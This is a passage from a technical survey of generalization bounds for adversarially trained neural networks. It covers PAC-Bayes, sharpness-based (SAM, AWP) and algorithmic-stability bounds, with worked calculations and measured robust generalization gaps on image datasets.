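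Xiao and colleagues therefore bound the change in the worst margin instead of the change in the scores. The shared-input argument from the covering-number proof applies here too. If x is the worst input for the network with the lower worst margin, then the two networks' worst margins differ by no more than their margins at x do.

The shared input lies in the ball, so its length is at most B + ε. The clean perturbation lemma applies to it with B + ε in place of B, and the rest of the proof goes through for worst margins. (The lemma as printed omits a condition that its proof uses, namely that ‖U_l‖₂ is at most ‖W_l‖₂/L. The noise chosen in the proof satisfies this for any κ small enough that a training example could exceed it.) The result for ℓ2 attacks is

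R(ε,0) − R̂_κ(ε,0) ≤ O( √( ((B + ε)² L² h ln(Lh) Φ + ln(Ln/δ)) / (κ² n) ) ).

Here R̂_κ(ε,0) counts a training example as a failure if some input in its ball has a margin of at most κ. Because R̂_κ(ε,0) is at least R̂(ε,0), the theorem bounds the robust population risk but not the exact robust gap. The same is true of Theorem 4 of Tsai and colleagues.

The formula reduces to the clean bound at ε = 0 and grows slowly with ε. In the one-weight example, an attack with ε = 0.1 raises the penalty from 0.168 to 0.172. For ℓ∞ attacks, √d(B + ε) replaces B + ε, as in the covering-number bound. With pixels between 0 and 1 and ε = 8/255, the attack increases this factor by about 3%.

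Xiao and colleagues show that the proof also works for attacks that are not confined to a small ball around the input. It allows any set of permitted inputs, with the largest norm of a permitted input replacing B + ε. A rotated photograph has about the same norm as the original, so the penalty is practically the same whether an attacker may rotate images or there is no attacker. Such an attack affects the bound only through the sample risk, which rises because of the training examples on which the attack succeeds.

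For residual networks, in which each layer adds its output to its input, ‖W_l‖₂ + 1 replaces each ‖W_l‖₂ in the bound. The proof for this case covers the change in the margin but not the rescaling step. Rescaling two layers of a residual network changes its function, so a full proof needs a substitute for that step, such as a separate noise level for each layer.

**Derivation for a joint attack.** The shared-input argument also covers an attacker who changes the weights, although no published theorem in this line makes the extension. Let the attacker choose a weight change v from a fixed element-wise ball along with the altered input, separately for each example. Two networks can then share both v and the input. If s_l is the largest spectral norm of an allowed change to layer l, the noise u moves the worst joint margin by at most

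2e(B + ε) · Σ_l ‖U_l‖₂ · Π_(j≠l) (‖W_j‖₂ + s_j),

provided that each ‖U_l‖₂ is at most (‖W_l‖₂ + s_l)/L. Leaving out the rescaling step, which would distort the attacker's ball, the remaining steps give a bound on R_each(ε,r). The attacker's change v makes the norms larger, while the noise u determines the divergence. In the earlier example with r = 0.01, s_l would be 3.17, enough to more than double a spectral norm of 2.

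### The earlier bound and its gradient assumption

Farnia, Zhang and Tse published a PAC-Bayes bound for networks under adversarial attack in 2018. It covers specific attack algorithms rather than the worst-case input, with a separate version for each algorithm. One is the fast gradient method, which moves the input a distance ε in the direction of the loss gradient. The attacker finds that direction by dividing the gradient by its length. When the gradient is nearly zero, a tiny weight change can reverse the direction and move the altered input to the opposite side of the ball of radius ε around the original input. They rule out this case by assuming that the gradient has length at least g at every input near the data.

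The assumption enters the bound through

C = (ε/g) · (‖W_1‖₂ ⋯ ‖W_L‖₂) · Σ_l ‖W_1‖₂ ⋯ ‖W_l‖₂.

Xiao and colleagues give the resulting complexity as Φ × (1 + C) for ReLU networks, while Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *S2O*, give it as Φ × (1 + C)² for smooth activation functions. The second version fits the argument better. The bound on the change in output grows by a factor of 1 + C, so σ must shrink by that factor, and the divergence, which contains 1/σ², grows by its square. The argument also needs smooth activations because the gradient of a ReLU network jumps as units switch on or off.

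With four layers of spectral norm 2, ε = 0.5 and g = 0.1, the extra factor C is 5 × 16 × 30 = 2,400, which makes the penalty about 2,400 times larger. The bound grows without limit as g approaches zero. Successful training makes this worse, because the gradient of the cross-entropy loss vanishes on examples that the network classifies correctly with near certainty.

The bound of Xiao and colleagues needs no such assumption and covers the strongest attacker. They infer that the extra terms in earlier bounds come only from the mathematics and do not contribute to poor robust generalization. They are right about where the terms come from, since a bound without them exists, but the conclusion about generalization does not follow. When the earlier and new bounds are both far above 1, removing a term is little evidence of what determines the actual gap.

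### Do the bounds follow the measured gaps?

Because ε changes so little, any large difference between the clean and robust bounds must come from the trained weights and their margins. Xiao and colleagues suggest that adversarial training produces a much larger Φ relative to the margin, and that this probably explains much of the larger gap. They trained VGG-19 networks on three image sets, with and without attacks. This report adds the ratios below to their figures.

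| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard gap | 1.13% | 9.21% | 23.61% |
| Clean bound | 1.33 × 10⁴ | 1.34 × 10⁹ | 3.41 × 10¹¹ |
| Input-robust gap | 9.67% | 51.41% | 78.82% |
| Robust bound | 3.23 × 10⁴ | 5.97 × 10¹⁰ | 1.66 × 10¹³ |
| Robust gap ÷ standard gap | 8.6 | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| Robust bound ÷ clean bound | 2.4 | 45 | 49 |

The bounds are higher for more difficult data, and both the bounds and the gaps are higher under adversarial training. However, the more adversarial training multiplied the gap on a dataset, the less it multiplied the bound. The gap grew by the largest factor on MNIST, where the bound changed least. The results are consistent with Φ contributing to the gap, but they do not show that Φ accounts for its size.

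All six bounds are vacuous. Xiao and colleagues name this as their main limitation and describe finding smaller norm-based bounds as an open problem. Because the penalty shrinks as 1/√n, reducing the robust CIFAR-10 bound to 1 would take about 10²⁶ images.

Better weights could not make the bound useful either. No margin can exceed √2 · Bβ^L, and the sum in Φ is at least L. For the largest σ that the proof allows, the divergence is therefore at least about 59L³h ln(4Lh) for any κ that could be useful. For a four-layer MNIST network with h = 128, the divergence is at least 3.7 million, and with 60,000 images the penalty is at least 31.

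### Correlated weight noise

The noise in these proofs is independent from one weight to the next. Jin and colleagues allow it to be correlated. Let Γ_l be the correlation matrix of the noise in layer l, and let Γ_l^c and Γ_l^r be the matrices that record how its columns and rows vary together. Up to constants, their theorem replaces the factor L²h ln(Lh) in the robust bound with

( Σ_l ( √‖Γ_l^c‖₂ + √‖Γ_l^r‖₂ ) )²

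and adds −Σ_l ln det Γ_l to the numerator. For independent noise in square layers, both matrices are h times the identity. The first expression is then 4L²h and the determinant term is zero, so the theorem gives back the earlier bound apart from a logarithm.

Optimizing the correlations can tighten the bound substantially, as Jin and colleagues conclude, but only if the noise was correlated to begin with. The determinant of a correlation matrix is at most 1, so the added determinant term is never negative. The eigenvalues of Γ_l^c add up to h², so its largest eigenvalue is at least h, and the same holds for Γ_l^r. Independent noise therefore minimizes every part of the formula that depends on correlation. With two weights in one row and a correlation of 0.6, for example, the determinant term rises from 0 to 0.45 and the largest eigenvalue of Γ^c from 1 to 1.6.

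The prover can also choose the noise and make it independent for any trained network, so the guarantee never needs to include the network's actual correlations. Jin and colleagues estimate correlations from the curvature of the loss and penalize them during training. This penalty may work, but their theorem gives no reason to expect that it will.

A second version of the theorem treats the noise as a weighted sum of one part estimated on clean data and another estimated on attacked data, with weights q and 1 − q. It assumes that the noise's correlation matrix is the same weighted sum of the two parts' correlation matrices. This is true only if the two parts are identical or one of the weights is zero. The formula would be correct if each draw came from one of the two distributions at random, with probabilities q and 1 − q, but the theorem requires Gaussian noise, and noise drawn this way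 is generally not Gaussian.

### The SAM theorem and its condition

The bounds so far use the margin to remove the noise from both sides. SAM's theorem leaves the noise on the sample side, where it becomes the quantity that training minimizes. Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, give the inequality behind it explicitly. For a network with k weights and Gaussian noise u,

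E_u[R(0,0) at w + u] ≤ E_u[R̂(0,0) at w + u] + √( (¼k ln(1 + ‖w‖²/(kσ²)) + ¼ + ln(n/δ) + 2 ln(6n + 3k)) / (n − 1) ).

The logarithm comes from using a prior wider than the noise. With prior variance σ² + ‖w‖²/k, the divergence is (k/2) ln(1 + ‖w‖²/(kσ²)) instead of ‖w‖²/(2σ²). The logarithmic form is much smaller when the noise is small.

Two further steps lead to the theorem of Foret and colleagues. In high dimensions, the length of the noise is almost always close to σ√k, so a ball of slightly larger radius r contains nearly every draw. The average sample risk under noise is then at most the worst risk in that ball plus a small correction. On the population side, the theorem needs the assumption mentioned earlier, that noise does not lower the risk:

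R(0,0) ≤ E_u[R(0,0) at w + u].

Under this condition, the inequality turns into the bound on the mixed gap given earlier.

The threshold classifier shows when the condition holds. With inputs uniform on [−1, 1] and the threshold at its correct value of 0, noise with σ = 0.08 raises the risk from 0 to 0.032. With the threshold at −1, where the classifier labels every input "plus", the same noise lowers the risk from 0.5 to 0.484, because only a move to the right changes any predictions.

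Jacobson and colleagues show that, for small noise and a smooth risk, the average risk changes by about ½σ² times the sum of the eigenvalues of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives), which measure curvature in different directions. They expect this sum to be positive after training because most eigenvalues should be positive. A majority doesn't guarantee a positive sum, since a few strongly negative eigenvalues could outweigh many small positive ones. However, in their direct tests on networks trained with weight noise, the test error rose steadily with the noise.

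### Noise at test time

Jacobson and colleagues then use the inequality for networks that really do run with noisy weights. Analog chips store weights as physical conductances, which vary from device to device and drift over time. The relevant population risk is therefore the average under noise σ_test, a random counterpart of the weight-robust risk. If risk rises with noise, a bound for some larger σ_train also covers σ_test:

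average population risk at σ_test ≤ average sample risk at σ_train + a penalty that decreases as σ_train grows.

Training noise larger than the noise expected in use may thus give a lower total, as long as the training risk does not rise too much. In experiments on CIFAR-100, noise was measured as a fraction of the largest weight in each filter. With test noise of 0.07, a ResNet-18 reached 59.39% accuracy when trained at 0.07 and 61.36% when trained at 0.08. With test noise of 0.05, training at 0.06 instead of 0.05 raised accuracy from 70.43% to 71.04%. With test noise of 0.02, extra training noise made practically no difference.

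The pattern fits the prediction, although the penalty is far too large for the theorem to determine the best training noise.

### AWP's argument and a misplaced 1/n

*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* applies the same kind of reasoning to adversarial training. Its equation 12 is

E_u[R(ε,0) at w + u] ≤ R̂(ε,0) + { E_u[R̂(ε,0) at w + u] − R̂(ε,0) } + 4√( (1/n)KL + ln(2n/δ) ).

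The expression in braces is the average sharpness of the robust sample risk. The last term as printed cannot be right, because it grows with n. With n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, the logarithm alone makes it 15. The factor 1/n should multiply both parts,

4√( (KL + ln(2n/δ)) / n ),

and the logarithm then contributes only 0.07. The paper puts the factor in the right place when it evaluates the term a few lines later.

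That evaluation contains a second slip. The paper sets σ = α‖w‖, so that the divergence does not depend on the weights, and gives its value as 1/(2α). With a prior centred at zero and equally wide, the correct value is

‖w‖²/(2σ²) = 1/(2α²).

For α = 0.01, this is 5,000 instead of 50. Strictly, σ cannot depend on the trained weights either, but using a grid of values fixes this, as before.

The paper then argues that the last term is a constant, so the sharpness term controls the robust gap. The average sharpness is at most the worst-case sharpness, which AWP minimizes, and the paper concludes that this justifies AWP theoretically. The argument depends on the constant being small enough to ignore.

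### Testing the argument with numbers

The following test is an original calculation, not a published result. AWP's main CIFAR-10 experiments use n = 50,000 images and a relative weight radius of r = 0.005. The smaller of the networks, a PreAct ResNet-18, has about 11.2 million weights. For the noise to match the perturbations used in training, its typical length σ√k should be r‖w‖. This makes α equal to r/√k, or about 0.0000015, and the divergence

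k/(2r²) = 11.2 million / 0.00005 ≈ 2.2 × 10¹¹.

The corrected complexity term is then about 8,500. The incorrect 1/(2α) gives about 10, which is also vacuous. The table shows the same calculation for larger noise and for the better prior in SAM's inequality, with δ = 0.05.

| Length of noise ÷ length of weights | AWP's form, corrected | SAM's form |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 8,500 | 24 |
| 1 | 42 | 6.2 |
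| 7.5 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| 42 | 1.0 | 0.18 |

To bring AWP's complexity term down to 1, the noise vector must be 42 times as long as the weight vector. Noise that large should make the network's predictions close to random guesses, so with ten classes the sample risk alone would be around 0.9. The better prior reduces the required length to about 7.5 times that of the weights, which is still far too much.

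At the other end of the table, where r = 0.005, the average sharpness in equation 12 is instead close to zero, even without AWP. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* reports that random noise clearly raised the adversarial loss of a network trained with standard adversarial training only when the noise was as large as the weights. Minimizing the worst-case sharpness at that radius can therefore hardly improve the sharpness term, which is already negligible next to another term of 8,500.

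A better-chosen prior and noise could give much better results than either column. Dziugaite and Roy achieved a divergence of about 0.01 per parameter on two-class MNIST. If the same were possible for the larger network, the compact PAC-Bayes formula from the first section would give a penalty of about 1.06, which is near the useful range. Xiao and colleagues also mention a 2023 bound by Mustafa and colleagues that is non-vacuous under adversarial corruption. It applies to networks whose weights remain random, so it avoids the loosening that comes from removing the noise.

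### What survives as a heuristic

The divergence formula still gives a reason to prefer minima that are flat on average over all directions, whereas SAM and AWP reduce the rise in loss along the worst direction they can find. Worst-case flatness implies average flatness at the same radius, but at the radii used in training, the average rise in loss was already tiny. The argument for AWP therefore has to rely on experiments, including the correlation between flatness and robust generalization gaps measured in the AWP paper.

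Even on clean data, that correlation depends on how flatness is measured. *Rényi Sharpness* (Zhang, Sun and Liu, 2025) cites evidence that the usual sharpness measures correlate only weakly with generalization in modern networks. It proposes measuring how unevenly curvature is spread over the directions in a layer, using the negative Rényi entropy of the Hessian's eigenvalues after dividing them by their sum. Multiplying a layer by a constant rescales all its eigenvalues by the same factor, so the measure doesn't change.

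In their experiments, the new measure correlates strongly with generalization, but their bounds cannot account for this. In one of the bounds, H enters a square root as −H/2 divided by 2(n − 1). For a layer with a million weights, H lies between 0 and ln(1,000,000), or 13.8. With 50,000 examples, going from the most uneven to the most even curvature changes the square root by at most 0.008, less than one percentage point of error.

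## Bounds from algorithmic stability

Bounds from algorithmic stability depend on the number of training steps, unlike the Rademacher and PAC-Bayes bounds, because they are based on how much replacing one training example changes the model as training proceeds. The number of steps matters because a network under adversarial training can get worse on new attacked inputs as training continues, which is called robust overfitting.

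### Uniform stability

Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, use a definition by Bousquet and Elisseeff. Take two training sets that differ in one example, and let w and w′ be the weights that the algorithm produces from them. The algorithm is γ-uniformly stable if, for every such pair of sets and every example z,

E[ ℓ(w; z) − ℓ(w′; z) ] ≤ γ,

where the expectation covers the algorithm's own randomness, such as the order in which it uses the examples. The expected generalization gap is then at most γ.

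The proof replaces a training example z_i with a new example z′ from the same distribution. The model trained after the swap has the same expected loss on z′ as the original model has on z_i, since each model is evaluated on one of its own training examples. For the original model, z′ is new data, so its expected loss on z′ is its expected test loss. The expected generalization gap is therefore the expected difference between the losses on z′ of two models whose training sets differ in only one example.

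For example, suppose an algorithm outputs the average w of n numbers between 0 and 1, and its loss on a number z is |w − z|. Replacing one of the n numbers changes the average, and therefore the loss, by at most 1/n, so with 1,000 numbers the expected gap between training and test loss is at most 0.001.

This argument needs a loss that changes gradually with the weights. It does not apply directly to error rates, because a tiny weight change can flip a prediction.

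### Gradient descent on a smooth loss

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) picks a random training example at each step and updates

w_(t+1) = w_t − α∇ℓ(w_t; z_i),

with step size α. Hardt and colleagues compare two runs that make the same random picks from training sets differing in one example. They assume that the loss is convex in w, that its slope is at most L, and that it is β-smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most β times the change in weights.

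With probability 1 − 1/n, both runs pick the same example. If α is at most 2/β, the step cannot push them apart. For the loss βw²/2, for instance, a step multiplies the distance between the runs by |1 − αβ|, which is at most 1. With probability 1/n, the runs pick the example that differs. Each then moves by at most αL, so the distance grows by at most 2αL. After T steps the expected distance is at most 2αLT/n, and the losses differ by at most L times that:

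expected gap ≤ 2αL²T/n.

With L = 1 and α = 0.01, each full pass through the data adds 0.02 to the bound.

Without convexity, a step can multiply the distance between the two runs by up to 1 + αβ even when both use the same example. For step sizes that shrink as c/t, Hardt and colleagues still obtain a bound of order T^q/n, with q = βc/(βc + 1) < 1. Their proof uses the fact that the two runs are identical until SGD first picks the replaced example.

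### Why the worst input creates a kink

Under an input attack, the worst-case loss over the ball takes the place of ℓ. The swap argument still works, because each example still has its own loss, but smoothness fails. Consider a regression with one weight, prediction wx, input x = 1 and target 1. The attacked loss is

h(w) = max over x′ in [1 − ε, 1 + ε] of (wx′ − 1)².

If w is just above 0, the attacker maximizes the loss by lowering the input to 1 − ε, and the slope of h is about −2 + 2ε. If w is just below 0, the attacker raises the input to 1 + ε, and the slope is about −2 − 2ε. The slope therefore jumps by 4ε at w = 0, even though the clean loss is smooth there.

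With ε = 0.1 and α = 0.01, suppose two runs are at −0.0001 and 0.0001 and both sample this example. Both move right, the left one by 0.022 and the right one by 0.018, so the distance between them grows from 0.0002 to about 0.0038. On a smooth convex loss, a small enough step could not have increased that distance.

Let J be the size of the jump. With a single weight, shared examples cannot push the runs further apart once they are αJ apart. With many weights, each step can move the runs apart in a direction perpendicular to the line between them. The squared distance then grows by (αJ)² per step, and the distance reaches αJ√T after T steps. In *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses*, Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2020) construct losses for which this happens, using at least min(T, 1/α²) weights. They also prove that the distance is at most of order α√T + αT/n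 for any convex loss with bounded slope.

The √T term doesn't contain n, but for SGD it is multiplied by min(1, T/n), because the two runs are identical until SGD picks the replaced example. The term therefore vanishes if T stays fixed while n grows. It persists only when training makes about one pass or more through the data, and adversarial training often makes 200 passes.

### Rates for adversarial training

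Xing, Song and Cheng (2021), in *On the Algorithmic Stability of Adversarial Training*, extend these results to attacked losses. They construct a smooth, convex clean loss whose attacked version is as unstable as the upper bound allows. Their bound falls to order 1/√n with T = n² steps of size α = n^(−3/2). They call this choice impractical, and with 50,000 images it would require 2.5 billion steps.

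Their convex bound does not contain ε, so it stays large even when the attack is negligible. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, remove this defect. They assume that the clean loss is smooth in the weights and that its weight gradient changes by at most λ per unit change in the input. For any two sets of weights, the worst inputs both lie within ε of the original, so they are at most 2ε apart. The gradient of the attacked loss therefore changes by at most

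β × (change in weights) + J, with J = 2λε.

In the regression example λ is 2 near w = 0, which gives exactly the jump of 4ε. For convex losses and α ≤ 1/β, each step then adds at most αJ to the distance, and

expected gap ≤ LJαT + 2L²αT/n.

At ε = 0 this is the bound for clean training. The table compares the rates, leaving out constants such as L and λ.

| | Convex, upper bound | Convex, lower bound on distance | Non-convex, steps shrinking as 1/t |
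|---|---|---|---|
| Hardt and colleagues, no attack | αT/n | – | T^q/n |
| Xing and colleagues | α√T + αT/n | min(1, T/n)·α√T + αT/n | (T/n)^q |
| Xiao and colleagues (2022) | εαT + αT/n | εα√T + αT/n | εT + T/n |

The lower bound in the last row omits the factor min(1, T/n), so it can hold only after about one pass over the training data. Both lower bounds apply to the distance between weights, for specially constructed losses. Two distant sets of weights can have similar losses, so these results limit what the proof technique can achieve, but they don't show that adversarial training must overfit.

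### What the bounds predict about long training

Xiao and colleagues (2022) add the optimization error, which falls as training continues, to get a bound on the total excess risk:

LJαT + 2L²αT/n + D²/(αT) + L²α,

where D is the initial distance from the best weights. The total is smallest at T = D/(α√(LJ + 2L²/n)). With L = D = 1, α = 0.001, n = 1,000 and J = 0.01, training should stop after about 9,100 steps, compared with 22,400 without an attack. They offer this as a possible explanation of robust overfitting and of the success of early stopping. Averaging the weights over the whole run also halves the bound on the gap.

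However, the linear growth of the attack term comes from a loose step in the proof. A lemma in the same paper shows that, for convex losses, gradients at two sets of weights can differ by more than J only if the step also pulls the runs together. Applying it to the squared distance, which the paper does not do, shows that a shared example adds at most 2(αJ)² to that square. Summing over the steps gives

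expected gap ≤ √2·LJα√T + 2L²αT/n,

which matches the lower bound up to constants once training has made a full pass. In the example, the attack term at 22,400 steps drops from 0.22 to 0.002, and the best stopping time moves by only about 1%. The ordinary term overtakes the attack term after (Jn/L)²/2 steps, which is 50 here and 125,000 for n = 50,000. So for convex losses, kinks are a weaker explanation of robust overfitting than the linear bound suggests.

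In experiments with a fixed learning rate and ε from 2/255 to 10/255, Xiao and colleagues found that robust test accuracy fell faster for larger ε, as both versions predict. The decline was close to linear in T for small ε and closer to √T for large ε. The convex theory does not predict a linear decline, so the non-convexity of networks probably contributes to it.

The bound is also far too large to predict an actual gap. In the main CIFAR-10 runs, the step sizes add up to about 4,100, assuming batches of 128 images. At ε = 8/255, the linear attack term is then about 260Lλ. With L = 1, this is below 1 only if turning every pixel from black to white changes the weight gradient by less than 0.004. With the √T version, the change could be as large as about 0.57, but that version holds only for convex losses.

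### Training methods that avoid the kinks

Xing and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the weights and inputs before computing each attack, so that training rarely lands on a kink in the loss. They prove that this improves stability for linear and logistic regression and for a smoothed hinge loss. In a regression with ten weights, noise of size 0.02 reduced the average rate at which the gradient changed from 179 to 168, and reduced the 99.9th percentile more, from 323 to 234. This is consistent with the idea that the noise mainly prevents rare, abrupt changes.

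Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond*, instead change the optimization problem. Their method, ME-A, keeps a second copy u of the weights and minimizes

R̂(ε,0) at w + (p/2)‖w − u‖²

over both. The best solutions are unchanged, because the penalty is zero when w = u. For a fixed u, the penalty makes the problem strongly convex in w, so replacing one example moves the exact solution by at most 2L/(pn) when the loss is convex. The minimum over w is a smooth function of u, so gradient steps on u are stable too.

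The method also covers non-convex losses if the clean loss is smooth. Adding a large enough multiple of ‖w‖² makes such a loss convex, and taking a maximum over inputs preserves convexity. A large enough p therefore gives a gap of order T^q/n, with no separate term in ε. The guarantee requires solving the problem over w to an accuracy of order 1/n, which is hard to verify for a deep network.

On CIFAR-10, ME-A raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 50.80% to 51.66% with the usual adversarial loss. With TRADES, a loss that penalizes differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked inputs, accuracy rose from 51.91% to 55.23%. But u is a running average of w, and Xiao and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that ordinary weight averaging, which lacks this guarantee, performs about as well. The improvement may therefore come from averaging rather than from the stability the theorem describes.

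They also report a toy problem with ten weights in which SGD's gap did not approach zero even with 100,000 examples, whereas ME-A's did. This is puzzling, because with ten weights in a bounded region the gap must shrink at about 1/√n for any algorithm. The measured gap may include optimization error.

The type of attack also matters. *Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training* attributes robust overfitting to the sign function in PGD. Linear regression provides some support for this explanation. Xing and colleagues note that an ℓ∞ attack creates kinks in the loss in many more places than an ℓ2 attack does, because ‖w‖₁ has a kink wherever any single weight is zero, while ‖w‖₂ has one only where all the weights are zero.

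*Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) replaces the worst case over training sets with an average, so its bounds reflect the data distribution. *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training* (Hosseini, Cao and Sayed, 2025) studies training across several connected computers with convex losses, and again obtains a bound that grows with ε and T.

### Weight perturbations and joint attacks

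Attacks on weights also create kinks in the loss. If the loss is a(w − z)²/2 and an attacker can move w by up to r, the attacked loss is a(|w − z| + r)²/2, whose slope jumps by 2ar at w = z.

*Stabilizing Sharpness-aware Minimization Through A Simple Renormalization Strategy* (2024) proves uniform stability for SAM on strongly convex losses and obtains a tighter bound than for SGD. Its version of SAM moves the weights by a fixed multiple of the gradient rather than a fixed distance, which avoids this kink. The tighter bound need not mean a smaller gap. On the quadratic loss above, replacing z by z′ in one of n examples eventually shifts the expected weights by |z − z′|/n under either method. (*On the Implicit Flatness Bias of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) analyses linear stability, which concerns whether training stays near a given minimum, not the effect of replacing an example.)

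As of October 2026, there appears to be no published stability bound for AWP or for worst-case attacks on inputs and weights together. The noise method of Xing and colleagues perturbs both, but its weight perturbations are random.

For per-example weight changes, the existing argument extends easily. Let the attacker choose v from a fixed Euclidean ball of radius r, separately for each example. For any two sets of trained weights, the worst changes v are at most 2r apart and the worst inputs at most 2ε apart, so the jump is at most

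J = 2λε + 2βr.

If training takes gradient steps at the exact worst input and weight change for each example, both convex bounds above hold for R_each(ε,r) − R̂_each(ε,r) with this J.

AWP instead uses the same weight change for every example in a batch, and R̂_shared(ε,r) uses the same one for the whole sample. The swap argument then fails, because replacing one example can change the loss on all the others. In the threshold classifier, for example, if left and right shifts cause equally many errors, a single new example can flip the worst shift from 0.08 to −0.08. Comparing two SGD runs has the same problem within a batch.

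The missing step is a proof that replacing one example barely changes the worst shared weight perturbation, or that any large change in it barely affects the loss. For input attacks, Farnia and Ozdaglar (2021) avoided kinks by assuming that the attacker's problem is strongly concave, so that its solution changes gradually. That assumption cannot hold for weight attacks on a convex loss, because the loss is also convex in the weight perturbation.

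## Robust generalization gaps measured in experiments

None of the bounds above comes close to the gap in a real network, so researchers have to measure it. They consistently find that the robust gap after adversarial training is several times larger than the standard gap after ordinary training, but they disagree about the cause. The main proposed causes are too little data, large weight norms and sharp minima.

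### Accuracy under attack needs more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argued in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that a training set can be large enough for a model to generalize to clean inputs but far too small for it to generalize to attacked ones. They studied two classes of points drawn from Gaussian distributions in d dimensions, centred at θ and −θ. In this setting, one training example can be enough for low standard error, but low robust error under an ℓ∞ attack requires a number of examples that grows roughly as √d, whatever the learning algorithm.

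A calculation with d = 3,072, the dimension of CIFAR images, shows the effect. Every coordinate of θ is 1, the noise has standard deviation 5 in each coordinate, and the attacker can move each coordinate by up to ε = 0.5. The linear classifier's weights w are the average of y·x over the training examples.

| Training examples | Standard error on new data | Robust error on new data |
|---|---|---|
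| 1 | 1.5% | 98.8% |
| 10 | below 0.001% | 7% |
| 100 | below 0.001% | below 0.001% |

With w scaled to length 1, the attack reduces the margin by 22 to 25 in every row. The average margin on new data rises from 11 to 30 to 50 as the noise in w averages out. A margin of 11 withstands random noise but not the attack. The classifier makes practically no robust errors on its training examples in any row, so the robust gap is nearly equal to the robust error on new data.

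Real images show a similar contrast. Xiao and colleagues trained VGG-16 networks on subsets of CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes:

| Training images | 10,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 | 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, clean accuracy | 26% | 44% | 54% | 60% | 63% |
| Adversarial training, accuracy under PGD | 12% | 15% | 17% | 18% | 19% |

Five times as much data raised clean accuracy by 37 points but robust accuracy by only 7. Each doubling of the data, from 10,000 to 20,000 and then to 40,000 images, added 3 points of robust accuracy. At that rate, reaching 63% would take another 15 doublings, or more than a billion images, though three measurements are too few for such a long extrapolation. The slow rise is consistent with Schmidt and colleagues' explanation but doesn't confirm it, since a network poorly suited to the task would also improve slowly.

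### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, showed that the length of training matters too. In their experiments, robust error on new images reached its minimum soon after the first cut in the learning rate, then rose while robust error on training images kept falling. Stopping training at the minimum matched the gains of nearly all newer variants of adversarial training. No other remedy they tried on its own, including weight penalties and data augmentation, did significantly better than early stopping.

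*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* repeats the experiment with the same settings on three image sets, including SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The table gives accuracy on new images, averaged over five runs, at the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy and after the last of 200 epochs (passes through the data).

| Dataset and attack | Robust, best | Robust, last | Clean, best | Clean, last |
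|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ℓ∞ | 53.36% | 44.49% | 92.18% | 89.85% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 52.79% | 44.44% | 85.57% | 84.56% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 27.22% | 20.82% | 56.33% | 54.61% |
| SVHN, ℓ2 | 66.87% | 65.03% | 93.69% | 93.25% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 69.15% | 65.93% | 89.57% | 88.96% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ2 | 41.33% | 35.27% | 62.65% | 60.50% |

Robust accuracy fell more than clean accuracy in every row. On CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ attack, robust accuracy fell by 8.35 points and clean accuracy by 1.01. The drops are slightly exaggerated because the best checkpoint was chosen by its performance on the test images. With 10,000 test images, that selection can add perhaps a point to the drop.

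In one CIFAR-10 run from the same paper, a PreAct ResNet-18 had 84% robust accuracy on training images and 43% on test images after 200 epochs, a gap of 41 points. The gap in standard training always stayed below 10 points. The best checkpoint came at epoch 103, three epochs after the first cut in the learning rate. Robust accuracy was then about 60% on training images and about 53% on test images, a gap of about 7 points.

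The gap therefore grew by about 34 points after the best checkpoint. Roughly 24 of these points came from a better fit to the training images, which would be harmless if the only aim were accuracy on new data. The other 10 or so, less than a third of the growth, came from robust overfitting in the sense of worse performance on new images.

### Standard and robust gaps for the same network

Xiao and colleagues measured both gaps for two VGG-19 networks on CIFAR-10, one trained with standard training and the other with adversarial training. They used PGD attacks with ε = 8/255, running 20 steps in training and 40 in testing.

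| | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean error, training images | 0% | 0% |
| Clean error, new images | 10.45% | 26.34% |
| Standard gap | 10.45% | 26.34% |
| Robust error, training images | 100% | 0.02% |
| Robust error, new images | 100% | 58.92% |
| Robust gap | 0% | 58.90% |

The gap in the bottom row is zero because the standard network misclassifies every attacked image in both the training and test sets.

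For the adversarially trained network, the difference between the two gaps has an exact interpretation. It equals the share of new images that the network gets right until someone attacks them, minus the same share for training images:

58.90 − 26.34 = (58.92 − 26.34) − (0.02 − 0) = 32.56 points.

After adversarial training, the attack caused almost no errors on the training images, but it still caused errors on 44% of the new images that the model classified correctly when they were unperturbed.

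This network has a much larger gap than the ResNet above, 58.9 points against 41, but almost the same robust accuracy on new images, 41% against 43%. Most of the difference comes from robust accuracy in training, which was 99.98% for this network and 84% for the ResNet. The gap can vary even for the same architecture. In the PAC-Bayes experiments described earlier, VGG-19 had a robust gap of 51.41% on CIFAR-10. Xiao and colleagues also cite later work that reduced the gap to about 20 points, with robust accuracy near 80% in training and 60% in testing.

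### Do larger weight norms explain the gap?

Xiao and colleagues use these measurements to split the robust gap into two sources. Their Rademacher bounds have the form C × W. The factor W is the product of the layers' norms divided by the margin κ, which they set at the 5th percentile of the training margins. C contains everything that does not depend on the trained weights. For L layers of width at most h, it is

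- B√L/√n in the standard bound;
- (B + ε)h√(L log L)/√n in the adversarial bound.

Switching from standard to adversarial training changes W, and the standard gap rises from 10.45% to 26.34%. Xiao and colleagues attribute this rise to larger weight norms, which a better training method might reduce. Attacking the adversarially trained network changes C, and the gap rises from 26.34% to 58.90%. They attribute this second rise to the min-max form of the adversarial loss and call it unavoidable.

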